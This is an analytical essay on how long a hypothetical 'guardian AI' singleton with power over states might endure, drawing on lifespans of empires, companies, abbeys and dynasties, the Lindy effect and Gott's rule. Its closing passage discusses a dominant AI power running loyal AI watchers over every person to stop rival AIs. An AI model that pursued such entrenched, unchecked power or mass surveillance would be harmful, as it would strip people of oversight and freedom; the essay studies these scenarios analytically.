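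The average of 463 years is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the gap between a wave of foundations and a wave of closures. Many of the abbeys dated from around 1100, so those that survived the Reformation and closed in 1803 had lasted about 700 years, however well or badly the monks had run them. The 150 abbeys are therefore not 150 independent trials. The same is true of a guardian AI's copies if one decision can shut them all down.

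### The famous survivors

The papacy, the Japanese imperial house and some very old Japanese companies show that an institution can last for more than a thousand years. People who expect institutions to last often cite these examples, but relying on them alone is survivorship bias. To estimate how likely an institution is to last that long, we also need to count the ones that started out in a similar position and disappeared.

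In a large group, some members will last a very long time by luck. If lifetimes are memoryless, the longest of N lifetimes will on average be about

(ln N + 0.58) × the mean lifetime,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For Ciliberti's 168 empires, with their mean of 298 years, this comes to about 1,700 years. So we should expect one empire to last roughly that long even if all of them faced the same danger. The survival of Rome or Elam is therefore weak evidence that its institutions were unusually durable.

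But luck of this sort does not explain the oldest companies, which must have faced a much lower hazard than listed companies do. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 100 million companies had the same hazard as the listed ones, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, reportedly dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006, when the Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets.

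Survivorship bias makes it hard to find out why these institutions lasted. Kongo Gumi was a family business with steady demand for its work, and either fact might have protected it. But there must have been many other family builders with steady customers, and we know little about the ones that failed in the seventh century. The papacy and the imperial house have a religious role, but so did many priesthoods and dynasties that no longer exist.

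The company records probably omit many short-lived firms, just as the databases of states may omit short-lived states. Almost no firm in the company records disappears in the first 20 years after 1950, and every firm that was already trading in 1950 lasts at least another 19 years. When Daepp and colleagues repeated their analysis using only data from 1975 onward, their estimates of firms' half-lives changed by less than two years.

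Rost and colleagues avoided this problem within their region by including every abbey they could identify. But the Benedictine order is itself famous for having lasted so long. Inauen and colleagues say they know of no comparable local organisations, including those of other religious orders, with such a record. A forecaster who uses these abbeys as the reference class for a guardian AI is therefore starting with the most durable example available.

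### Comparing the classes

The forecast depends heavily on which class of institution is used for comparison. If a guardian had a constant hazard and the companies' half-life of 10 years, its chance of lasting 200 years would be about one in a million. With the abbeys' half-life of 500 years, it would be about 76%.

Some of the difference is probably due to how easily people could replace each institution. A government can write a new constitution in a few months, and shareholders can sell a company even faster. An AI with the power to overrule states would be much harder to replace, so the short lives of constitutions and companies are probably a poor guide to how long it would last. They may be a better guide to how soon people would want to change the terms its founders set.

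| Class | Study | Sample | Typical life | Hazard with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient empires | Arbesman | 41 | Mean 220 years | Constant |
| Empires | Ciliberti | 168 | Mean 298 years, median 210 | Constant |
| States before 1800 | Scheffer and colleagues | 324 | Mean 326 years, by Kemp's figure for states | Rises for about 200 years, then constant |
| Constitutions | Elkins and colleagues | 792 | Median 18 or 19 years | Rises at first, then falls |
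| Listed companies | Daepp and colleagues | More than 25,000 | Median about 10 years | Roughly constant |
| Benedictine abbeys | Rost and colleagues | 150 | Mean 463 years | Unclear, because closures came in waves |

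## Does long survival so far predict long survival to come?

Some things can be expected to last longer the longer they have already lasted, which writers on forecasting call the Lindy effect. If one book has been in print for three years and another for three hundred, we would expect the newer one to go out of print first. The effect would give us little reason to expect a new guardian AI to last long, but much more reason if it had already lasted a thousand years.

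### From comedians to old books

The term "Lindy effect" comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians used to meet. In 1964 the writer Albert Goldman described a belief among them that comedians who appeared on television every week would soon run out of material, shortening their careers. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name for a different rule, that a person's output will continue, on average, for as long as it already has.

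Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, extended the rule in his 2012 book *Antifragile* to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan, such as a book or a technology. If a book has been in print for forty years, he expects it to last another forty, and if it is still in print ten years later, he expects another fifty. He took this as a sign of strength, and thought that such things age in reverse and that some of them gain from shocks.

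These writers were not all making the same claim. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, separates a broad version, in which expected remaining life increases with age, from a narrow one, in which remaining life equals age. The broad version holds whenever the hazard keeps falling. The narrow version is much more demanding. As Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, proved, it requires lifetimes to follow a power law. If something has already reached age t₀, its chance of reaching a greater age t must be

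S(t) = (t₀/t)^α,

where the exponent α sets how quickly the chance falls. The yearly hazard at age t is then about α/t.

α is 2 if the mean remaining life equals the present age, and 1 if the median does. When α is 1, the formula becomes S(t) = t₀/t, so a thing has a one-in-three chance of reaching three times its present age and a one-in-four chance of reaching four times. The mean remaining life is then infinite, because a few enormously long lives dominate the average, so the two forms are incompatible.

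Taleb has since proposed a model with an even smaller exponent. In it, an institution's strength drifts up and down at random, and the institution ends when its strength falls to some minimum. This gives an exponent of one-half and a median remaining life of three times the present age.

| Exponent | Remaining life | Chance that a 2,000-year-old church lasts another million years | Chance that a one-year-old guardian does |
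|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mean equals age | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 | Median equals age | 0.2% | 1 in a million |
| 1/2 | Median is three times age | 4.5% | 0.1% |

All of these chances are far higher than the 1 in 10^1974 that a constant hazard of 1/220 would give. But they differ so much from each other that long survival so far is not enough, alone, to give a forecast. Ord warns against using the rule for extreme cases like these, since it may hold only over a limited range of ages and the far end of the curve lies well beyond any data.

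### How a constant hazard can look like growing strength

Taleb's explanation suggests that old things have become sturdier. Ord's main result is that long survival so far can predict long survival to come even when nothing has become sturdier.

He begins with a problem that Pierre-Simon Laplace posed two centuries ago. An urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and the first n balls are all white. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). That is 10% after eight white balls and 1% after 98. The chance falls because we have learned that the urn probably contains few black balls, not because the urn has changed.

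Ord then does the same with a hazard. Suppose an institution has a constant yearly hazard k that nobody knows, and we treat every value from zero up to some maximum K as equally likely. For any particular k, the chance of lasting t years is exp(−kt). Averaging this over all the possible values of k gives

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt).

As t grows, exp(−Kt) soon becomes negligible and leaves 1/(Kt). The chance that an institution of age t₀ reaches age t is then 1/(Kt) divided by 1/(Kt₀), which is t₀/t. This is the median form of the Lindy effect, derived here from a constant hazard.

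Suppose half of all institutions are fragile, with a 1 in 50 chance of ending each year, and the other half are sturdy, with a 1 in 1,000 chance. If nobody can tell them apart, we would estimate a new institution's chance of ending at about 1% a year. After 200 years, only 2% of the fragile ones remain, compared with 82% of the sturdy ones. An institution that has lasted this long is therefore almost certainly sturdy, and our estimate drops to about 0.14% a year.

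An institution can even look Lindy while it is getting weaker. Ord repeats the calculation for a hazard that grows as a power of age, and still gets a power law. If the hazard rises in direct proportion to age, the exponent is 2, which gives the mean form of the Lindy effect. A church could become more fragile every year while each further year of survival gave us better reason to think it was one of the sturdier churches. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life.

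The power law continues indefinitely only if the hazard might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the hazard has a known minimum above zero, the chance of survival eventually declines exponentially again. In the example with two hazards, the estimated hazard can never fall below 1 in 1,000, so after several centuries further survival barely changes the estimate.

Even a very small minimum yearly risk would make surviving a million years very unlikely. Suppose we knew that the 2,000-year-old church faced at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of some fatal event each year. On the median form, its chance of lasting another million years would drop from 0.2% to about 1 in 11 million. If we were only 90% sure of the minimum, the chance would be about 0.02%, nearly all of it from the possibility that there is no minimum. The church's long history doesn't help us decide whether there is one, because a yearly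 risk of 1 in 100,000 would still have given it a 98% chance of getting this far. For the same reason, we could not conclude from a guardian's first few thousand years that it was safe for a million.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the median form by a different argument. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He saw no reason to think that his visit came at a special point in the Wall's life, so he gave the visit a 50% chance of being in the middle half of that life. A visit at the start of the middle half would leave the Wall 24 more years, three times its age, and a visit at the end would leave it two years and eight months, a third of its age. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range. Gott (1993) published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

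Gott named his rule after Copernicus because it assumes that we are not observing a thing at a special point in its lifetime. The rule predicts with 95% confidence that a thing's remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age, and it gives a one-half chance that the thing will last at least as long again. For *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, the 95% range is another 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

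Gott tested the rule on 44 plays running in New York on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted range. He also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power that day. Assuming that none would still be in power after the age of 100, 94% left office within the range.

These results are less impressive than they sound, partly because the ranges are so wide. The musical *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, so the rule gave it between 100 days and 415 years more. For human spaceflight, then 32 years old, Gott (2007) gives a range of another ten months to 1,248 years. More importantly, a population can pass this test without following a Lindy pattern. People don't follow one, because they age, but Ord mentions that Gott did a similar calculation with world actuarial tables and found that 96% of people should die within their predicted range.

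The physicist Carlton Caves explains in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that if we come across something in progress and don't know when it began, we can reasonably assume we are equally likely to have found it at any point in its life. Once we learn its age, that reasoning no longer applies. We should then start from what we already believed about how long such things last, rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age, and keep the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Gott knew when the Berlin Wall had gone up, so his forecast should have depended on what he knew about walls and governments.

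Gott has also defended the rule by starting from almost complete ignorance, with equal weight on every order of magnitude of lifespan. He then gives less weight to longer lifespans, because an observer would be less likely to see a long-lived thing so early in its life. Caves replies that an observer is also more likely to find a long-lived thing still in existence, and that this cancels the adjustment. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) makes a similar reply to arguments that humanity will probably end soon, by arguing that each of us is more likely to exist if humanity has a long future, because more people will then live.

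According to Caves, Gott's prediction is justified only when we cannot identify a natural timescale for the thing in question. Human institutions have one because their managers and supporters change over about 30 years, so an institution's long survival under earlier generations may be little evidence of how it will fare under the next. His example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting another 492 years. If its risk of ending is a constant 1 in 60 a year, the chance is 0.03%, and if the risk starts from the same timescale but falls slowly with age, the chance is about 3%. A guardian AI might not have generations of staff, but its hardware would wear out and new generations would still replace the people living under it.

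Caves also proposed a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. Gott's rule gave each of them an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long, and Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008), which restates the argument, reports that all six dogs had died.

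In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland think this criticism is unfair to Gott, who said that evidence about actual lifespans should override his rule. They defend the basic idea for cases where we have no such evidence. If you knew nothing about geysers and came across two, one that had been shooting for a few minutes and another for years, you would be more surprised to see the older one stop while you watched. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that someone without data should go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that data may be hard to get and that people sometimes need an estimate in the meantime.

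That seems a reasonable defence of the rule as a stopgap, but it gives little reason to rely on the rule for institutions, since historians have collected data on many of them. We have no data on guardian AIs, so we must decide whether to treat them as something entirely unknown or as a new member of a familiar class.

Even as a stopgap, the rule needs care, because it gives strange answers when we apply it to two things at once (Brian Weatherson, *Against the Copernicans*, 2007). Suppose one play has been running for longer than another. They have been running together for exactly as long as the newer play has been running, so the rule gives the same chance of both continuing as of the newer one continuing. That is possible only if the older play is certain to outlast the newer one. Some readers replied that the rule covers only a single process about which we know nothing else.

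A guardian would have this problem because its protection depends on its existence, its power and its purpose. If all three began on the same day, the rule would give each an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, and would give the same chance to all three lasting that long. If they could fail independently, the combined chance should be only 12.5%. Anyone using the rule has to decide which of these it applies to.

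### Calibration and accuracy

Ord accepts that the Lindy estimate, which guesses that a thing's remaining life equals its present age, is well calibrated. If we apply it to every member of a population in every year of its life, half the guesses will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of lifespans. But the estimate can still be very inaccurate.

Suppose that everyone lived to exactly 80. The Lindy estimate would give a 20-year-old another 20 years instead of 60, and a 60-year-old another 60 instead of 20. It would be too low for the first half of each life and too high for the second, with an average error of 40 years. Someone who knew that everyone died at 80 would make no error. The Lindy estimate is as accurate as possible only when lifetimes follow the power law with an exponent of 1.

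Gott's rule also gives a higher estimate of remaining life the longer something survives, so its overestimate is largest just before the end. One reader of Weatherson's article gave the example of the Berlin Wall, which had stood for 28 years at the start of November 1989. The rule gave it a 97.5% chance of lasting at least another eight months, but it came down that month. If people relaxed their precautions as a guardian's record grew longer, they would be least prepared when it failed.

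### What the records show

Researchers can test for a Lindy effect by checking how the hazard changes with age or by plotting the number of survivors against age. If the plot is a straight line with only the number of survivors on a logarithmic scale, the lifetimes are memoryless; if it is straight with both axes logarithmic, they follow a power law. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes the plotting test and finds memoryless extinction among the artiodactyls, the hoofed mammals that include deer and pigs.

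Few of the institutions described earlier fit the narrow version of the Lindy effect. A listed company's risk of dying doesn't depend on its age, and Scheffer and colleagues found that states become more likely to end as they age, which is the opposite of the Lindy effect. Constitutions seem to become somewhat safer after about 20 years, but their risk of ending falls far too slowly to fit the narrow version.

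Very young companies and Roman emperors fit the Lindy effect best, since their hazards fell roughly in inverse proportion to time. Richmond and Roehner's formula for new American businesses corresponds to an exponent of about one-half. That is a strong Lindy effect, but it is limited to young companies, as the hazard of older ones is flat. A plausible explanation is that badly conceived businesses fail quickly, so the ones that remain are better.

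A similar weeding-out seems to happen to text on Wikipedia. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) sorted nearly 10,000 pieces of text into six groups and found that the hazard fell with age in every group. It fell most steeply for the most changeable text, which is odd if survival is a sign of inherent durability. The paper suggests that the volatile facts that last through many edits are those that editors have repeatedly approved.

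Weeding-out can also make a mixed population Lindy even when none of its members are. Ord gives the example of radioactive isotopes. Each isotope decays at a constant rate, but the longer a sample of an unknown isotope lasts, the more likely it is to be a slow-decaying one. We can apply this to institutions by imagining equal numbers with half-lives of 10, 150 and 500 years, roughly those of listed companies, ancient empires and Benedictine abbeys, each with a risk of ending that doesn't change with age.

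| Age reached | Average hazard per year | Median further life | Lindy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 100 years | 0 |
| 100 years | 0.28% | 290 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.15% | 480 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.14% | 500 years | 10,000 years |

During the first few centuries, survival greatly raises an institution's expected remaining lifespan, because it means the institution is probably not like a company. After a thousand years, nearly all the survivors are like abbeys, and further survival raises the expectation almost no further. By 10,000 years, the Lindy estimate of remaining lifespan is twenty times too high.

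We are in a similar position with a guardian AI. We don't know which class of institution it would most resemble, but we would learn more during its first century. The mixture's hazard levels off at the hazard of its most durable members, so the forecast depends on whether we include a class with a hazard near zero. The historical record contains no such class. Adding one requires an argument about the guardian's design, for example that it could keep making itself more secure.

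### Does a new guardian have a track record?

The median form gives a one-year-old guardian a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another million years. This figure is too low if we know anything about the guardian beyond its age. In Ord's calculation, it depends on a very high maximum hazard K, which means that when the guardian was switched on we thought it might well fail within days.

If we could rule out the highest hazards in advance, the odds of long survival would improve. If K is the maximum yearly hazard, the chance of surviving t years is about 1/(Kt) when t is large, so knowing K improves the odds about as much as 1/K years of past survival. Suppose we were sure that a guardian would be no more fragile than an ancient empire, with a hazard of 1 in 220 per year. The guardian would start with the equivalent of a 220-year record and have about a 1 in 4,500 chance of lasting a million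 years. But we would need good grounds for being sure, and an AI could fail in ways that an empire could not.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses power laws to estimate how long an alien civilisation's detectable signals might last, and acknowledges that this assumes alien technologies develop much as ours have. A Lindy estimate for an AI guardian would rely on human history in the same way.

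A guardian might build up a record sooner if many copies of it ran at once. Engineers often have to estimate the failure rate of equipment that has never failed, and they can learn more by running many units at the same time. If 1,000 copies each ran for a year without failing, and any failures would be independent, that would be as informative as one copy running for 1,000 years without failing. On the median form, any one copy would then have a 0.1% chance of lasting another million years.

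A guardian with many copies could most easily survive independent failures, because the remaining copies could replace the one that failed. The greater danger is a fault that all the copies share, or an event that affects them all at once. Running 1,000 copies for a year in the same world provides little more than one year of evidence about these dangers. The copies would be most useful if the builders put them in very different conditions, so that a shared fault had more chances to appear.

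Ord notes that repeated experiments on a single object could show whether it really grows stronger with age or whether the fragile members of its group just fail first. Nobody can rerun an empire, but builders could restart the same AI many times from the same saved state and see how often it failed and at what age. These trials would take place in a simulation or under close supervision, so they could miss dangers that arise only when the AI has real power. After a major upgrade, it would also be unclear how much of the old record still applied.

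An AI's faster thinking would help only if the builders ran it fast during testing and much more slowly once it was in charge. An AI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would do a thousand years' worth of thinking in its first year. That might be good evidence about errors that build up with each decision, but not about earthquakes or political opposition, which wouldn't come any sooner. And if the AI kept thinking at the same speed, the next million years would contain a billion years' worth of thinking. On the median form, its chance of getting through them without such an error would be 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million again.

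## Did states die by conquest or from within, and what changes without rivals?

Since 1816, most states that lost their independence lost it to another state by force. The causes before then are much less clear, and very large empires may have fallen mostly from within. The cause matters because a singleton would have no rivals to conquer it. How much longer a guardian AI would last than a state therefore depends on how much of the danger to states came from rivals, from internal breakdown such as rebellion or civil war, and from natural shocks such as drought.

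### What ended states?

The best modern record is *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's book about invasion and occupation over two centuries. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Of the 207 states on Fazal's list, 66 had died by 2000, most of them violently, according to Linda Kinstler's Hebrew essay *How States Die* (2026). The list leaves out indigenous nations, and Fazal thinks including them would add many deaths in North America and Australia.

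Fazal (2022) explains in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared about every three years between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. A quarter of the 207 states is about 50, which suggests that force caused roughly three-quarters of the 66 deaths. She adds that there were about a third as many states then as now. With about 65 states at a time, one death every three years gives each state about a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year, close to the 1 in 220 for ancient empires.

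The risk to people was lower than the risk to states. In a typical decade between 1850 and 1940, perhaps 1% of the world's population came under new rulers through conquest, according to The Economist. That is about 0.1% a year, a fifth of the risk to states, so the states that died must have been mostly small.

Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so other states are almost certain to be the main cause of death in her data. By this definition, Russia survived the revolution of 1917, because it remained independent even though the rule of the tsars ended. We can therefore learn much less from her figures about how governments lost power than about how countries lost their independence.

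Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states lying between two rivals were the most likely to die, and that a state's power had little to do with its survival. Each rival fears that the other will take the land between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland in this way between 1772 and 1795. If several great powers shared an AI guardian, each might likewise try to seize it for fear that another would do so first.

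About half of the states that died violently later came back. Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* mentions Fiji, Korea and Cambodia, which regained their independence as colonial rule ended. Conquest left their people in place, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of a state's return. A guardian that lost its power might also return if people wanted it back and somebody had kept a copy of it.

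Nobody has yet compiled the causes of death for earlier states on a large scale. The MOROS dataset does not record why its states ended, though Kemp hopes to add this. That would be difficult, since historians have proposed more than 200 contributing causes for the fall of Rome alone.

### A simulation of three thousand years

Without such data, the most detailed figures come from a computer simulation. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates states competing for regions of about 25,000 square kilometres across Europe, Asia and Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Every two years, each state's population grows and the state tries to take neighbouring land. It succeeds if it can bring at least 20% more warriors than the defender. Supplying warriors gets harder with distance from the state's central depot, so even a state with weak neighbours eventually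 stops expanding.

The warrior elite keeps growing after the territory stops, and its members compete for limited wealth. Once their numbers reach 85% of what some region can support, a civil war splits the state in two.

Over 32 runs, 30% of states broke down like this and their neighbours annexed the other 70%. Large states were more likely to break down, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them, and all the largest empires fell from within. They did not last correspondingly longer than smaller states. Calculations suggest that a small state starting alone on a large plain would break down after about 500 years. The states that emerged from a breakdown lasted only about 200 years, because they started with larger populations and filled up sooner.

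These percentages come from Bennett's rules, not from records of how real states ended. The simulation reproduces where large states were located fairly well, accounting for 73% of the spatial variation in the historical data, but a model with a different mix of causes might do equally well. Any simulated state that stops growing must eventually have a civil war unless someone conquers it first, so the largest empires had hardly any other way to end. Bennett also left out plagues and famines, and his steppe nomads can extort payments from farming states but cannot conquer them, so the simulation could not produce the Mongol conquest of China.

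The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the real share. The pattern among the largest states is more believable, because a state that nobody can conquer must end some other way, if it ends at all.

### What happens when one cause disappears?

Conquest and civil war are competing risks, so when one ends a state, we can't see when the other would have. Suppose states last 220 years on average, with conquest ending 70% of them and internal breakdown ending the rest. If both risks are constant and independent, removing conquest cuts the yearly hazard by 70%, to 0.3/220, or about 0.14%, and raises the mean lifespan to 220/0.3, or about 733 years. The chance of lasting 1,000 years rises from 1% to 26%, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years is still only about 1 in 800,000.

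This calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that an old state is no more likely to break down than a young one. Suppose instead that the internal hazard starts at zero and rises in direct proportion to age. The chance of lasting t years is then

S(t) = exp(−kt − ct²/2),

where k is the constant hazard of conquest and c is the amount by which the internal hazard rises each year. Conquest still ends 70% of states and the mean life is still 220 years if k is 0.7/220 and c is about 7.6 in a million. Without conquest, k becomes zero and the mean rises to only about 455 years. Conquest had been ending many states before they reached the ages at which they were most likely to break down.

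Bennett's simulation is closer to a more extreme case, in which every state that escapes conquest breaks down at the same age. In all three rows of this table, states at risk of conquest last 220 years on average, and rivals conquer 70% of them.

| Internal risk | Mean life without conquest | Chance of lasting 1,000 years without conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 733 years | 26% |
| Rises in proportion to age | 455 years | 2% |
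| Ends every state at the same age | 378 years | 0 |

It is hard to tell which row is closest to reality. If states age as Scheffer and colleagues found, with a risk that rises for two centuries and then levels off, the answer probably lies between the first two rows. But *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization*, a statistical study of unrest, finds that older states are less likely to become unstable. If internal risk falls with age, removing conquest would raise the mean lifespan to more than 733 years.

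Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, estimated how the risk of regime change varied with a regime's age in 48 African countries and found no single pattern. In 56% of the countries the risk rose and then fell, and in 22% it fell and then rose. Each country's curve is based on only its own few regime changes, so many of these shapes could be due to chance.

The assumption that the causes are independent is also doubtful. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues call conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts "proximate causes", and argue that we also need to know what made a state unable to withstand them. The archaeologist Tim Kohler likewise told ScienceBlog that researchers tend to concentrate on external drivers. If invaders mostly conquer states that are already failing, stopping the invaders won't make states last much longer. For example, if every conquered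 state would have broken down 50 years later, removing conquest would raise the mean life only from 220 to 255 years.

A world without rivals might also have fewer revolutions, because wars are expensive and armies sometimes turn on their governments. Russia's revolution, for example, came in the third year of a war the country was losing. Records of when and why states ended cannot settle how strongly rivals affect the risk of collapse from within, because nobody can observe when a conquered state would otherwise have ended.

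### The case that rivals shorten a regime's life

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that rivals can bring down a totalitarian regime without invading it (Econlib, 2005). Such a regime lasts only if its future leaders continue to believe in it. But to keep up with richer rivals, it has to let those leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn demoralises them. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with and no better-run country for its officials to envy.

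Caplan's main example is the Soviet Union. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report his view that party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously "richer and happier". The Soviet Union broke up largely peacefully, unlike most earlier empires, according to The Yale Review's *History Is Repeating Itself in Ukraine*. A historian would probably classify this as internal breakdown. But if Caplan is right, the country's rivals helped cause it, and a count of conquests understates the danger from outside.

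Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past instability is weak evidence about a unified world, because such a world would have no outside rivals. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. MacAskill agrees that worldwide institutions could last longer for this reason, and adds that a dictator who never had to answer opposing arguments might never improve.

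In 2008 Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand (reproduced in Econlib 2008). If such governments ended at the same rate as ancient empires, only 1% would last that long, so his estimate would be too high even if one were certain to arise. If their mean lifespan were 733 years, 26% would last that long, and his estimate would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of one arising. His estimate makes sense only if a world government would last considerably longer than an empire.

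Having no rivals would not be enough to make a regime last. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the regime would also have to eliminate internal resistance and political and social change.

### The case that rivals keep institutions competent

Bostrom noted that rivals also give some protection against a stagnant government. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep making the same mistake for a long time, which is part of why Hanson expects one to rot.

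There is some evidence that conflict makes states stronger. Reviewing a book by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, Gleditsch reports that this argument holds both for recognised states and for groups, such as rebels, that control territory without recognition. Survivorship bias could explain part of this, because the states that conflict weakened most were the least likely to survive.

Steppe nomads may have had a similar effect on ancient empires. The largest states in Europe and Asia roughly quadrupled in size within about 200 years around 600 BC, and some historians think these states were responding to mounted raiders. Bennett's simulation reproduces this growth, but he assumed that states improve their armies when they face a more efficient enemy, so the simulation shows only that the explanation could work.

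With no rivals to exploit its weakness, a guardian could become less competent without losing power. But it would still need to be competent to protect people. After three centuries without a serious threat, it might respond badly to a new engineered disease. Its builders could have other AIs stage mock attacks on it, though these would test it only against dangers that someone had thought to imitate.

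### States that had few rivals

The period since 1945 is the closest we have to an experiment in removing conquest. Fazal found that violent state death almost stopped after the Second World War, which she attributes largely to a norm against taking territory by force. By The Economist's count, conquest brought fewer than 100,000 people under new rulers in 40 years, excluding Ukraine.

Countries lasted longer, but some were worse governed. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend their territory. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep neighbours out. Governments also interfered in other countries without moving borders. In the 1980s, South Africa prolonged Angola's civil war by intervening in it.

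Regimes still changed often. In Cherif and Barley's data for 1946 to 2008, autocracies and democracies each lasted about ten years on average, and regimes between the two lasted about five. Some of these changes were peaceful reforms, and many of the countries were newly independent, so the end of conquest was not the only difference from earlier periods. Even so, protecting a state from its neighbours seems to do little to keep its regime in place.

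China offers a longer test, since for much of its history it was far more powerful than any neighbour. Eleven dynasties ruled all or most of the country between 221 BC and AD 1912. Eight fell to rebels, usurpers or their own generals, and the Mongols conquered the Song. The other two fell to a mixture of internal conflict and invasion. Civil war had already weakened the Western Jin when invaders took its capital, and Chinese rebels captured Beijing from the Ming a few weeks before the Manchus arrived.

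These dynasties lasted about 160 years on average, compared with 220 for ancient empires. So dominance did not bring them long lives, and most of them died from within, like the largest empires in Bennett's simulation. Kemp mentions a possible reason, suggested by a study that found a power law in the lifespans of 22 Chinese dynasties. The study proposed that the dynasties showed self-organised criticality, in which strain builds up until a small event can set off a collapse of almost any size, as one more grain can start a landslide on a pile of sand.

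However, China was never free of rivals. Steppe nomads threatened it for most of this period, and several dynasties bought them off with gifts and trade concessions. The cost of defence may have helped cause some of the rebellions.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was more isolated. They ruled from 1603 to 1868 and severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s. Their 265 years in power are not remarkable, because 30% of regimes would last that long at the hazard rate of ancient empires. But the way their rule ended fits both sides of the argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The shogunate fell 15 years later. Isolation had let it neglect its defences safely for two centuries, and it was badly prepared when the isolation ended.

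A singleton would be more secure than the shoguns as long as there was no outside power to send a fleet. The Chinese case is more worrying, because most of those dynasties did not need a foreign enemy to bring them down. An AI might not share their internal weaknesses, though, since many of these came from ambitious people, disputed successions and hungry peasants.

MacAskill describes another way conquest could end, with several powers still in place. If defence became much easier than attack, each could hold its territory indefinitely. Guardians in that position could still learn from one another, and people could see whether another guardian was doing better. But castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, so this arrangement would last only if no one invented a better means of attack.

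### Natural disasters

Nobody knows what share of states died because of natural shocks. Droughts and earthquakes coincided with the end of some states, but others survived similar disasters. Bennett's simulation omits plagues and famines, so it cannot help estimate that share.

Natural disasters that could end civilisation everywhere are much rarer. Ord has estimated the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give civilisation about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. A guardian as vulnerable as humanity would therefore be more likely than not to fail within that time from natural risks alone.

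Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a prepared AI would be much less vulnerable. It could spread copies of itself, and everything it needed to rebuild, across many places. Biological diseases would not infect it. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight for several years and kills crops. An AI with nuclear power or enough stored energy could keep running in the dark. A large enough asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but the one that killed the dinosaurs was the largest in the past 100 million years and did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. An advanced AI could probably also detect and deflect asteroids.

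This is a good argument that the AI would survive, though some events are worse for machines than for people. A severe solar storm, for example, could damage power grids across much of the world while harming few people directly. The builders could protect against that too if they planned for it.

The argument is weaker as a case that the AI's protection would survive, because a guardian also has to keep people alive, and they need food as well as stored electricity. To feed eight billion people through several years without sunlight, the AI would need enormous food reserves or a way to grow food indoors on a huge scale. If most people starved, it would have failed as a guardian even if it survived as an institution.

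### The rivals a singleton might still face

A singleton has no rivals by definition, but some could emerge later. The most obvious is a second AI that people build in secret, or that develops from one of the singleton's own systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant power could prevent this by running enough loyal AIs to watch everyone who might try. They estimate that computing power at least similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI watcher would cost about $88,000 a year, and one for each person on Earth would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, a watcher would cost about $2,400 a year after 20 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think that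 much less surveillance would probably be enough, mainly to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving the singleton's territory.

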